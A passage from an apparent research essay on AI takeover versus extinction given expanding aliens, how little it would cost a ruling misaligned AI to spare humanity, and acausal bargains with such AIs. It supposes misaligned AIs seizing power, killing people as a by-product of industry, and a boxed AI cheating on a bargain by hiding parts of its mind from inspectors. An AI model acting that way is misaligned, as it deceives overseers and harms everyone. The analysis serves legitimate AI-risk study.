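*qRm* + (1 − *q*)*rRa*

With *q* at one half and the other numbers as before, that is 2.5 + 21 = 23.5, so the loss from the takeover is 76.5. With no aliens it would be 97.5. The recovered share now affects the size of the loss, and its effect grows as the AI becomes more likely to stay at home.

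Riché uses one half for this probability in his calculations. He argues that an AI needs less ability to destroy humanity than to destroy it and survive afterwards, since surviving requires keeping its machines running without human workers. Developers may also train AIs to place little value on their own survival or on having large effects, and some of that training might last. If an AI killed everyone and then broke down, the outcome should be counted as extinction, whatever the event is called.

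People have long disagreed about how far to trust the usual picture of an AI that kills everyone and then spreads through space. An early online discussion, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, opens with the claim that a rogue AI would probably keep the surrounding region for itself. One participant agreed that advanced AIs seem likely to acquire resources, whatever their goals, but would not put more than 90% confidence in any such prediction about a technology that did not yet exist. Another noted that the arithmetic depends on the assumption that whoever reaches a region first can hold it. If late arrivals could take space by force, aliens might recover some of it even from an expanding AI.

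### Is an alien civilization worth as much as an Earth-born one?

Estimating *a* is much harder than estimating *r* because it requires judging what aliens want and which of their wants matter. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* introduces the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, under which an expanding civilization from Earth would produce about as much expected value per unit of resources as other expanding civilizations.

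"A civilization from Earth" here includes those that misaligned AIs would build, so the hypothesis compares *a* with the average of *h* and *m*, weighted by how likely each is. It does not require aliens to be as good as humans who keep control. In the example above, an *a* of 0.5 fits the hypothesis if an expanding civilization from Earth has about a 47% chance of being under human control, since 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.05 is about 0.5. Someone who thinks humans will almost certainly lose control should expect a much lower *a*, unless they have a reason to think aliens are better at keeping control.

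Riché combines this hypothesis with the claim that aliens would take most of the space anyway, and calls the combination the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis. If both parts hold, whether Earth ever produces an expanding civilization makes little difference to the long-run future, although it still matters which kind it produces. On his figures, aliens would take 84% of the space that an Earth-born civilization would have taken and create 90% as much value per unit of it, so about 75% of that civilization's expected value would exist without it.

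The 90% is a guess, set cautiously below his best estimate of 95% to 99%. His 80% interval runs from 0.25 to 2, meaning that aliens might do anywhere from a quarter as well to twice as well with each unit. Across that range, the 75% becomes anything from 21% to 168%. At the top, an Earth-born civilization would be taking space from aliens who would use it better.

### The case for similarity

Riché starts from the mediocrity principle, the assumption that one is typical until there is evidence otherwise. Without evidence that distinguishes an Earth-born civilization from the others, we should expect the same value from each. His fullest argument, *The convergent path to the stars*, adds that people can hardly predict what any civilization will do with galaxies over billions of years, so a modest human difference, such as being a little kinder than chimpanzees, tells us little about the final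 result. The estimates should differ much only if humanity were very unusual in a way whose long-run effects we understood.

In the rest of the argument, Riché tries to show that humanity isn't very unusual, at least among the civilizations that count. He considers only the individuals who shape an expanding civilization at its start. On Earth, these might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top ten thousand if power is more spread out. He also weights alien civilizations by how much space their descendants will take, so the ones that arise early and expand successfully dominate the average.

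These individuals emerge from a series of contests. Life based on carbon and water probably produces civilizations sooner and more often than life based on any other chemistry. Only some planets stay habitable and varied for long enough, and on each of them the first species able to build a technological civilization shuts out later ones. That species likely lives on land and in groups, and is good at learning from others. Regions then compete, followed by states, companies, and finally the people who direct the most advanced AI. A contest may leave a single winner or remove only a quarter of the field. Riché also expects similar problems to push separate species towards similar norms, just as evolution has repeatedly produced similar body parts.

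This makes it plausible that the builders of expanding civilizations have similar abilities, but the case for similar values is weaker. Valuing trade or science helps a society win such contests, and some norms of fair dealing might too. But none of these contests obviously selects for caring about strangers, animals or digital minds, and those concerns are likely to determine whether a galaxy full of computers is a good place. A society can also win by authoritarian means. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) says humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilization. In a passage that Riché's introduction quotes, he responds to the suggestion that only peaceful species would reach space by arguing that a species could stop fighting itself through a strict hierarchy or through loyalty that doesn't extend beyond the group.

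### The case against

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, judge the future by the preferences people would have after long and careful reflection. Those preferences probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so a civilization descended from humans is more likely to share them than an alien one. Since that civilization will also have powerful tools for getting what it wants, people should prefer it to the alien one.

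Ignorance about the far future doesn't remove this advantage. Suppose a unit of space is worth 1 if the civilization holding it ends up with values you would endorse on reflection, and 0 otherwise. You might give an Earth-born civilization a 20% chance of that and an alien one 5%. Even if you were very unsure of both figures, space held by the aliens would be worth only a quarter as much in expectation. Riché can fairly reply that nobody knows how to defend the 20% or the 5%, but the mediocrity principle justifies equal figures only if you have no reason at all to expect a difference. Having the same kind of brain as one of the two civilizations gives you some reason to expect one.

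The answer depends heavily on what values are. If moral truths exist and intelligent beings can work them out as they do mathematics, aliens are as likely to find them as humans are. Humans have the advantage if values are instead products of a particular history. Arepo, a commenter on Tabarrok's essay, added that even then the advantage might not last, because human descendants would hardly keep today's values for billions of years. This is one of the better arguments for treating aliens and human descendants as similar. It fails if values can become fixed early, and Forethought thinks people now alive may well see moments when particular values and distributions of power become effectively permanent.

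Expanding aliens can give someone who expects human expansion to be bad a reason to want humans to survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine two people, Ana, who thinks human settlement of space would do more harm than good, and Chris, who thinks the reverse. Suppose Ana sets *h* at −1 in the model. If space would otherwise stay empty, she prefers extinction, worth 0, to human expansion, worth −100. If aliens would instead recover 84% of the space and do twice as much harm with it as humans would, extinction is worth −168, and Ana should want humans to survive. If the aliens are only 10% worse than humans, extinction is worth about −92, so she still prefers it, though by far less than when space stays empty.

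For Chris, who sets *h* at 1, the benefit of human survival falls from 100 to 58 if aliens are worth 0.5, and rises to 142 if they are worth −0.5. This is why Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the prospect of alien settlement should move pessimists considerably towards preventing extinction and move optimists only moderately away from it. Their conclusion depends on the premise that aliens would be worse than humans.

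Tomasik is close to a real-life Ana. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving happiness out of the count. He thinks humans are more compassionate than most civilizations, partly because they seem far more empathetic than most animals and partly because people approve of the morals they grew up with. The second reason is as much a reason to suspect bias as a point in humanity's favour. He also thinks humans could be worse in one way, because minds they designed would be more like human minds and so might be more capable of what humans recognize as suffering.

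Tomasik then calculates how likely alien settlement must be for human settlement to reduce expected suffering. Suppose settlement under human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and alien settlement 1 unit. Human settlement is then preferable if the chance of aliens coming later exceeds 50%. But human values may not control what leaves Earth. If there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI or blind competition takes over and causes 1 unit instead, expansion from Earth causes 0.75 units on average, and the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. Finnveden's recovered share of 64% is below the 75% threshold and Riché's 84% is above it, so the conclusion depends on which estimate is used, even though the two come from similar models.

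The threshold rises further if rogue AIs are especially harmful, even if aliens are just as likely to build them. If a rogue AI causes *K* units of suffering, and humans and aliens each have a 50% chance of producing one, the chance of alien settlement must exceed (*K* + 0.5)/(*K* + 1). That is 50% for a harmless AI, 75% when *K* is 1, and 87.5% when *K* is 3. As the harm from AI grows, the difference between humane and inhumane builders matters less, and leaving space empty looks better by comparison.

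In a 2021 passage quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that such comparisons can be robust with a sample of one species. Humans have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and they are more prone to planned aggression than most primates. He adds that beings with values unrelated to human ones might create less of what humans value and also less of what humans dread, though he suspects the second effect is small.

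A participant in a 2025 online symposium rejected similarity on different grounds, arguing that people on Earth can steer the human future towards what they judge best but cannot influence what aliens do. Riché answered that his hypothesis concerns the average value of each kind of future, not how much anyone can change it. The participant replied that he had not misunderstood, and that futures vary widely in value but he can influence only the human one. The two positions can be partly reconciled. If good work over the next century could raise the average value of an Earth-born civilization from 0.5 to 0.8 per unit, then 0.8 is the right figure to compare with aliens, provided the work is likely to happen. Aliens will steer their own futures too, but that helps only if they steer towards things worth having, so the argument again depends on the dispute about values.

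### How much worse is a misaligned AI?

In 2022, Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, made a rough guess at how four possible futures for a region of space would rank. From best to worst, they were a human civilization with the help of well-aligned superintelligence, humans who never build superintelligence, a randomly chosen alien species pursuing its considered values, and a misaligned AI. He suspected that value drops by a large factor at each step.

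He ranked aliens above AI because evolution made both humans and aliens, so their values are more likely to overlap. He recognized that this overlap could also do harm, because creatures that care about the same things as humans can make those things worse as well as better. The worst non-human futures he imagined also came from conscious aliens. He still expected alien control to be much better on average than an empty universe, and he gave close to zero probability, in all the cases he considered, to a future deliberately designed to be as bad as possible.

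Soares doubted that most aliens are conscious. He gave a 25% to 33% chance that many advanced alien species are sentient, assuming his picture of consciousness has no huge mistake in it, and he put the chance of such a mistake at about a quarter. But he thought people might come to value an alien culture with no inner experience if it had a rich history and interesting minds. He also guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If humanity somehow never built superintelligence, he gave it a 50% chance of being overrun by evolved aliens, a 30% chance of being overrun by a misaligned AI that aliens had built, and a 20% chance of keeping its own region of space. He stressed that he had made these numbers up quickly and might change them.

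If value falls by a large factor at each step down Soares's ranking, the share of space that aliens recover is almost irrelevant. Suppose each step divides the value by ten, a number Soares does not give. Then *h* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.001. With *R* at 100 and *r* at 0.84, human control is worth 100, extinction 0.84 and a takeover 0.1. Extinction is still better than a takeover, but both lose more than 99% of the value of human control, even though aliens recover most of the space after extinction.

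In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the concern that favouring humans over AIs in this way is prejudice. They say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have nothing like human values. They want people to build superintelligence eventually, after learning far more about how to do it. They object to a misaligned one because it probably wouldn't want to fill space with flourishing minds of any kind, might not be conscious itself, and would use its head start to prevent other civilizations from existing. In a parable by Soares, such an AI tears apart the stars of young alien civilizations and builds elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch.

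On the other side, they quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Other writers have argued that misaligned AIs might create some positive value, or a great deal of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe one way suffering could arise: an AI creates vast numbers of digital minds as workers and doesn't care how they feel. In the model, that would make *m* negative.

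### What would follow for priorities

Much work on AI safety aims to raise the chance that Earth produces an expanding civilization with good aims. Riché argues that if aliens would make up for most of the loss when no civilization expands from Earth, people who care about the long run should instead try to raise the chance that Earth's civilization has good aims given that it expands.

He compares four idealized uses of effort. In his optimistic scenario, people align AI half of the time and then always expand, while a misaligned AI expands half of the time and produces nothing of value. Something therefore expands from Earth in 75% of cases, and two thirds of those expansions are good. Suppose a good human civilization is worth 1, and aliens would replace 75% of the value of an average Earth-born civilization in the same space. Space left to aliens is then worth 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. Making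 sure that something expands from Earth gains 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17, compared with 0.67 if aliens are ignored. Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding gains 0.5, compared with nothing if aliens are ignored.

The pessimistic scenario is the same except that alignment succeeds only 1% of the time. Riché also assumes that a probability is easiest to change when it is near 50%. The table below shows the value of each use of effort as a percentage of the value of the best use in the same scenario. In each cell, the first figure is for the case where aliens make up for none of the loss, and the second is for the case where they make up for 75%.

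| Use of effort | Optimistic scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from nuclear war or engineered disease | 56% → 14% | 26% → 6% |
| Making a misaligned AI less likely to expand | 0% → 56% | 0% → 19% |
| Making whatever expands more likely to be good | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Splitting effort between making expansion likely and making it good | 78% → 57% | 63% → 53% |

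The third row ranks first whether or not there are aliens. The large changes are in the first two rows. The second row gains less in the pessimistic scenario because Riché assumes that aliens are about as bad at alignment as humans are, which makes the space they recover nearly worthless too. Someone who thinks humans are unusually bad at alignment should rate that row higher.

These comparisons count only the long-run use of space. A nuclear war or a pandemic would still kill people now alive, and Riché says that the near-term reasons for preventing them remain. He also suggests that, by the long-run measure alone, AI control, the attempt to keep AIs that may be misaligned from doing damage, could do less good than it appears to, or even harm. Control works best on early and fairly weak AIs, some of which might be able to destroy humanity but not to settle space afterwards, leaving it to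 aliens. Stopping them could therefore be less useful, or harmful, if a stronger misaligned AI followed. Riché thinks harm is pretty unlikely, and controlled AIs might also help to solve alignment in the meantime.

His proposal for the second row, "Plan B", is to give early AI systems an active preference against settling space. People could remove the preference later if the AI turned out to accept correction. In the starting example, the plan would raise the value of a takeover from 5 to 42, all of it created by the aliens. It would lose the 5 if there were no aliens, and 0.8 if the aliens were no better than the AI. For anyone who expects a misaligned AI to fill space with suffering, the plan is worthwhile whether or not aliens exist.

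The plan is meant for cases in which training has failed. If developers could not give an AI the aims they wanted, it is unclear why this one would survive. Finnveden makes a similar argument about training AIs to be kind. If AIs have disempowered humanity, people evidently had little control over the AIs' values, so the attempt to make them kind matters less. A preference for staying at home might be easier to instil than a full set of human values, but it would have to hold even though distant resources are useful for almost any large goal.

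The older forum discussion reached a related conclusion without a detailed model. In reply to a commenter, the original poster imagined one advanced civilization for every hundred galaxies, each able to reach its neighbours' galaxies as well as its own. A neighbour could settle the hundred galaxies around Earth and do something valuable with them after a disaster with biotechnology or nanotechnology, but not after a rogue AI. On this view, risks that would take space from aliens deserve more effort than risks that would leave it to them.

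One reply estimated that preventing a misaligned AI's expansion is about three times as valuable as preventing extinction. This assumes that aliens are as good as humans, that the AI is worth nothing, and that aliens recover about 70% of the space. Extinction then loses only 30 units of value out of 100, while the AI's expansion loses all 100. The multiple is 2.8 with Finnveden's 64% and about 6 with Riché's 84%. It falls quickly if aliens are worth less than humans, to about 1.6 (95/58) with the model's starting numbers and barely above 1 with the steps of ten applied to Soares's ranking.

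Another participant argued that the priority could still be justified even if alien values were nothing like human values. Under evidential decision theory, someone who works to protect space for civilizations with different values gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. Some of those agents may be protecting space for civilizations whose values humans would like. This argument assumes that distant agents reason enough like people on Earth for one side's choice to be evidence about the other's, instead of assuming that aliens have good values.

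## How little would it cost a ruling AI to leave people alive?

Anyone bargaining with a misaligned AI to spare people has to offer it more than it would lose by sparing them, so every bargain in the following sections depends on the size of that loss. Most estimates put the loss below a billionth of everything the AI could ever own, though a billionth of the reachable universe is still about 20 galaxies.

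### Why people would die by default

An AI could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead. Redwood Research expects that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, people would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth.

An economy in which machines do all the work can build its own workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the output of such an economy would double roughly every year, even with the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions. The estimate uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

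Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model Earth-like planets on which energy use keeps growing exponentially. The surface warms, living things suffer, and eventually the planet loses its liquid water. A rough calculation shows how soon this could happen. Ord puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts, and the sunlight that Earth intercepts is some 17,000 times that. If power use doubled every year, it would match the sunlight in 14 years. Earth would then have to shed more than twice as much heat as it does now. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the average surface would go from about 15°C to above 80°C, even before extra water vapour trapped more of the heat. (This assumes that the power comes from a source such as nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight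 that would have warmed the planet anyway.)

An AI might also use up the planet deliberately. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, also from the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn Earth's matter into probes. They also expect it to surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm), which would leave Earth dark. Leaving a gap for Earth is probably possible but would take work. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so they would keep drifting into the gap, and their infrared glow would overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

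### The price of a delay

The most obvious thing an AI would give up by sparing people is Earth, or the sunlight that falls on it. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares asking an AI for that much with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. The share is far smaller for an AI that plans to use every star in the reachable universe. Ord counts at least 10²¹ of them, so permanently losing Earth, or even the whole Solar System, would make almost no difference to the AI's total resources.

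A ruling AI would lose far more by delaying its expansion into space than by leaving people the resources they need to live. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization able to travel between stars could launch the settlement of the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and material. How soon it can begin matters most to such an AI, and its first factories are on Earth. If protecting people slows those factories by a month, every later launch may leave a month late, and by then some galaxies will have moved out of reach.

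The edge of the reachable universe, 16.5 billion light years away, comes closer by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is about 3/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. For a month, the loss is

1/5,000,000,000 × 1/12 = 1/60,000,000,000

which is about a quarter of a galaxy. The share is nearly the same for slow ships as for fast ones, because slow ships have less to lose in the first place.

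Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also estimated how much an AI would gain by killing people. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) estimated how much it would lose from a delay if aliens were expanding towards Earth.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Preserving Earth's environment | Probably under 1 in a billion |
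| Redwood Research | Keeping people physically alive (probably under a month's delay, very likely under a year's) | Probably well under 1 in a billion |
| Redwood Research | Keeping people only as uploads | Around 1 in a trillion, perhaps less |
| Christiano | Resources gained by killing people | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion |
| Ord | One year of delay | 1 in 5 billion |
| Ord, divided by 12 | One month of delay | 1 in 60 billion |
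| Matolcsi | One year of delay, with aliens approaching | At most 1 in 100 million |

At Ord's rate, five years of delay would lose a billionth of the reachable universe, and a little under two days would lose a trillionth. Christiano's range therefore corresponds to a delay of between two days and five years, and his own guess for the delay was closer to a month than a year.

Matolcsi's figure is higher because an AI that starts late loses space to expanding aliens as well as to cosmic expansion. He argues that these aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common they would already have taken Earth. His limit on the loss is slightly too low if they are on every side. Suppose the AI and the aliens both expand at the speed of light and meet halfway, 50 million light years out. A year's delay moves the meeting point half a light year closer to Earth.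 This shortens the distance by one part in 100 million, which reduces the volume the AI reaches by about three parts in 100 million.

In the grabby aliens model, the meeting comes much later, between 200 million and 2 billion years from now. By the same geometry, a month's delay would then lose between one part in 1.6 billion and one part in 16 billion. Expanding neighbours could therefore make the loss from sparing people 4 to 40 times larger than Ord's figure suggests, but still less than a billionth.

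The AI might also lose nothing by leaving people alive. Matolcsi points out that a sensible AI would make sure it could trust its probes and its own successors before sending them to distant galaxies. If that takes longer than protecting people, protecting them causes no delay. The AI could also build its main industrial base on Mars. Ord makes a similar point about waiting before humans settle space, where a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

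### Earth, bodies or uploads

"Leaving people alive" could mean several things, some of which would take more of the AI's resources than others. The most demanding is to preserve Earth roughly as it is, with its oceans, climate and wildlife. The AI would have to limit industry on the planet and do more of its early building in space. Even if this delayed its expansion by three years, it would lose only about one part in 1.7 billion of the resources it could reach, at Ord's rate.

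An AI would give up less if it only kept people physically alive, because they don't need a living planet. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, hold back while it moved everyone in, and then wreck the environment outside. Running the shelters afterwards would take almost none of its resources. A human body needs about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output.

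An AI would give up the least by scanning people's brains and keeping the scans as software, known as uploads. Scanning everyone also takes time, so uploading saves time only to the extent that it is faster than building shelters. Redwood Research counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. By that definition, an AI could keep a copy of everybody and still have killed most of them. Even consent is doubtful if the only other choices are death and a cramped shelter. A scan that nobody ever runs is hard to distinguish from death, although storing it might satisfy an AI that only wanted something to trade later.

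### When a tiny motive is enough

Yudkowsky uses the comparison with Arnault to answer people who think AIs will leave Earth alone just because space is so big. He argues that knowing the size of a fortune barely helps us predict whether its owner will part with $77, since the owner also has to want to. People couldn't simply buy the sunlight either, because an AI would sell it only if they could use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make itself.

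Redwood Research agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would let them die, but argues that a very small motive might be enough. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and one part in 60 billion of that is about $1,700. Humanity spends far more than that on causes most people hardly think about. An AI that cared this much about keeping people alive, whether for their own sake or because somebody elsewhere would reward it, would have enough reason to wait a month.

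This argument covers only deaths from industrial growth. An AI might also kill people to win or keep power, and it would then give up much more by sparing them. If sparing its opponents raised its chance of defeat by one in a million, it would lose a millionth of its expected resources, which is 60,000 times what it would lose by delaying a month. A tiny motive to spare people would also do little to restrain an AI with stronger reasons to want them dead.

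Redwood Research gives three ways in which an AI's small motive to keep people alive could fail to prevent even deaths from industrial growth, and estimates the chance of failure at around 20%.

The AI might be impatient. Ord's figure assumes that a galaxy settled in a billion years is worth as much as one settled tomorrow. If the AI instead values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about one part in 1,200 of the value by waiting a month, which is 50 million times Ord's figure. Such an AI would barely care about distant galaxies. It would want what it could use soon, and Earth is a large part of that. But Redwood Research notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, particularly if much of the value has gone by the time it wins, and more reason to accept a deal people offer it now.

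Several AIs might also be competing. If they all delay their growth by a month, the group loses one part in 60 billion, but if only one does, its rivals pull ahead. With output doubling every year, as in Binder's estimate, an AI that falls a month behind an equal rival has about 6% less industry, and if output doubles every month, it has half as much. That gap could decide a war, and Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by agreeing to wait together, if they can make and enforce such an agreement. Binder doubts that human governments could all hold back from building automated economies, since any country that went ahead would soon be vastly richer. AIs may be better at keeping agreements, but they would also be tempted to get ahead of their rivals.

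The third possibility is that the AI never makes the effort to keep people alive. People and organizations are bad at pursuing small aims that take few resources but have nothing to do with their main work, because organizing anything often takes more effort than the benefit is worth. Redwood Research thinks an AI could fail in the same way but probably wouldn't, since one already running a vast industrial project might find it easier to add a minor task.

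### Does caring slightly mean giving a slight share?

A reader of the Redwood Research notes objected that the argument confuses caring slightly about something with giving it a small share of one's resources. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like people a little and still prefer a galaxy. To use even a billionth of its resources on people, it would have to like variety or value each extra galaxy less than the last.

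The reply is that a small motive, as the notes use the term, means the AI would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when the choice arose. People often behave like this. Even fairly committed utilitarians, who want to produce as much good as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Redwood Research concedes that an AI would not spare people if it cared only about how matter ends up arranged.

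Another reader doubted that an advanced mind would keep giving a fixed share of its resources to minor concerns as those resources grew, because a general habit of doing so would badly damage its abilities. Redwood Research replied that advanced AIs could plausibly have aims whose fulfilment doesn't simply increase with the amount of matter they control, and that these aims might be quite unlike human ones.

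How much an AI must value people to leave them alive depends on how it values resources. An AI that gives people a fixed share of its resources would accept a month's delay even if that share were only one part in 60 billion. An AI that values galaxies in proportion to their number would have to value humanity's survival more than a quarter of a galaxy, which on Ord's count is at least 12 billion stars, or about one and a half for every person alive. Nobody has shown which kind of AI would result from training. Human preferences show that the first kind is possible, but humans formed those preferences without ever having galaxies to use.

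The first reader also objected that if tiny preferences can decide what happens to Earth, an AI might have many of them, and most would not involve leaving people as they are. It might want to make Earth beautiful, save its ecosystems or fill it with intelligent life, and kill everyone in the process. The reply is that the AI could satisfy several small preferences at once by remaking the planet and keeping people alive somewhere else, which would take very few extra resources.

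The difference between shares and absolute amounts also matters to an outside party that offers an AI something in return for sparing people. Suppose the AI values galaxies in proportion to their number, and sparing people would delay it by a month, which would lose it a quarter of a galaxy. It would not accept a planet in exchange. The offer would have to be worth more than a quarter of a galaxy, after allowing for the chance that the AI never receives it.

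## Could distant survivors or aliens pay an AI to spare humanity?

An AI that has taken over would lose very little by sparing people, but it would still need a reason to do so. One possible reason is a trade with distant civilizations that kept control of their own AI. Those civilizations could devote part of their resources to the aims of AIs that took over elsewhere, and those AIs could let their makers live in return. The trade would be acausal because neither side ever hears from the other.

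The payers could be aliens or other humans. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of history, and each branch has a weight that acts as a probability. If chance events could have changed how AI turned out on Earth, people keep control in some branches and lose it in others.

Matolcsi's version, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, offers ten planets for one. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary aim. Where it rules, it leaves people the Earth. Where people rule, they give ten planets to paperclips. Counting all the branches, the AI ends up with more paperclips than if it had killed everyone, provided it cares about paperclips in branches it will never see. (Matolcsi would pay through simulations, but he thinks this amounts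 to the same deal.)

### The price

Let *p* be the combined weight of the branches where people keep control, so that AIs rule in the remaining 1 − *p*. Survivors spend a fraction *f* of their resources on the AI's aims, and sparing people costs the AI a fraction *c* of its own. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount gains from the trade when

*pf* > (1 − *p*)*c*

The smallest payment that works is therefore (1 − *p*)*c*/*p*. For small *p* this is close to *c*/*p*, so halving the survivors' weight roughly doubles the payment needed.

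| Survivors' weight (*p*) | Cost of sparing people (*c*) | Smallest payment (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 9 billionths |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 millionth |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10 times everything they own |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 1% |

In the top row, the survivors would give up about 180 of the 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe. The third row is impossible because they would have to give up more than they have. For any deal to go through, *p* must be at least about as large as *c*.

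Soares at first objected to Matolcsi's proposal because he thought it required the AI to give up its universe. He withdrew the objection after Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the AI would only have to give up a planet's worth of resources. Soares agreed that if humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of what it has there, the offer is worth 1/(*XY*) of a universe, which can exceed the resources needed to keep people alive.

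Greenblatt then suggested that evolved life might control about 1% of everything and use a millionth of that to save others from their AIs, for a total of one part in 100 million. That is ten times what is needed if sparing humanity takes one billionth, and about 600 times what a month's delay would lose at Ord's rate.

### Who would want to pay?

The AI gains only if *pf*, the amount people give, is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, the amount they receive. Counting all the branches, people therefore always give more resources than they get back. Anyone who values resources strictly in proportion to their quantity should refuse. The deal makes sense only for people who think saving everyone on a doomed Earth matters more than filling some extra planets with good lives.

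Matolcsi is one of them. He grants that the trade is bad under total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of well-being, but he gives a lot of weight to not wanting his friends and their children killed. Soares guessed that survivors would have better uses for their resources, because one big universe might be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that the survivors don't all have to agree. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the reachable universe, 80 people would together own one part in 100 million, which is his upper limit for the share that a year's delay would lose.

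Those people might not keep their word. They would be safe by then, perhaps a million years later, and paying would feel like throwing planets away. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour such a vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the money. Even if an AI thinks the survivors are only 50% likely to pay, they can make up for this by doubling the payment they promise, which is easy in the top rows of the table but impossible near the limit.

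### Why half the universe is out of reach

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she expects the player to take both boxes. Soares's 2022 argument against hoping for gifts from an AI rests on that detail. If she filled the box regardless, functional decision theory would recommend taking both, since the player would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 in the other box. An AI that follows the theory pays only when the other side's behaviour depends on whether it will pay, rather than out of friendliness.

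Soares applied this to people who have an AI locked in a box and hope to release it in return for half of the universe. They study how it works, understand some of it, and decide there is a 50% chance it will keep the bargain. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems much better than nothing, so they let it out. But they would also have released an AI that intended to cheat, because it would have looked the same to them. So the AI gains nothing by keeping its word, and if it cheats it gets the whole universe instead of half.

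For the deal to work, people would have to see how the AI will decide in the distant future, when it is far more capable. It would have a strong incentive to hide a few parts of its mind where they can't inspect them. Soares added that anyone able to read a mind that well could probably build an AI that treats people well without any bargain.

We can put a number on this dependence. Suppose the payers judge correctly with probability *q* whether an AI spares its makers, and pay only if they think it does. Sparing people then raises the AI's expected payment by (2*q* − 1)*f*, and the condition becomes

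*p*(2*q* − 1)*f* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If the payers are guessing, *q* is one half and no payment is large enough. At 55% accuracy, the payment has to be ten times as large as with perfect judgement. With *p* at 0.1 and *c* at 10⁻⁹, that payment is only 90 billionths of what the survivors own.

To obtain half the universe (*c* = 0.5), however, the survivors would need a weight above one third, even with perfect judges and even if they offered everything they have. At exactly one third, they would give up their third of reality in exchange for half of the other two thirds, which is also one third. So the trade cannot enlarge humanity's share of the future. Soares also noted that friendly aliens who want more flourishing civilizations would do better to build them where no AI is using the resources.

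His arguments are not equally strong against every bargain for something as small as the Earth. The dependence argument rules out a bargain between an AI and its own makers, even for one star. He put a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, but thought a superintelligence could review what people had checked and become sure enough that they had missed the relevant part of its mind. Survivors elsewhere, however, might be excellent judges of how such AIs behave, because they would have superintelligent help and as long as they liked to work it out.

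Soares also argued that people couldn't specify what they wanted built with their half, since "good" would need an exact translation into the AI's own concepts. A request to leave people alone on Earth is much easier to specify. Matolcsi compares interpreting such a request to the guesses an AI makes in training about what its trainers will reward. Soares's remaining objection, that distant payers have countless other things to buy, applies to a slice of any size.

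### Cooperation without a deal

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a related route that needs no explicit bargain, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If you play against a near copy of yourself, your cooperation is strong evidence that the other player will cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

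Oesterheld extends this to the like-minded agents that a vast universe probably contains. If you take their values into account where you live, they are more likely to take yours into account where they live. The link to any one of them may be weak. He compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is unlikely to be blue, but the box almost certainly holds hundreds of blue ones. The comparison fails if either all of the links hold or none do.

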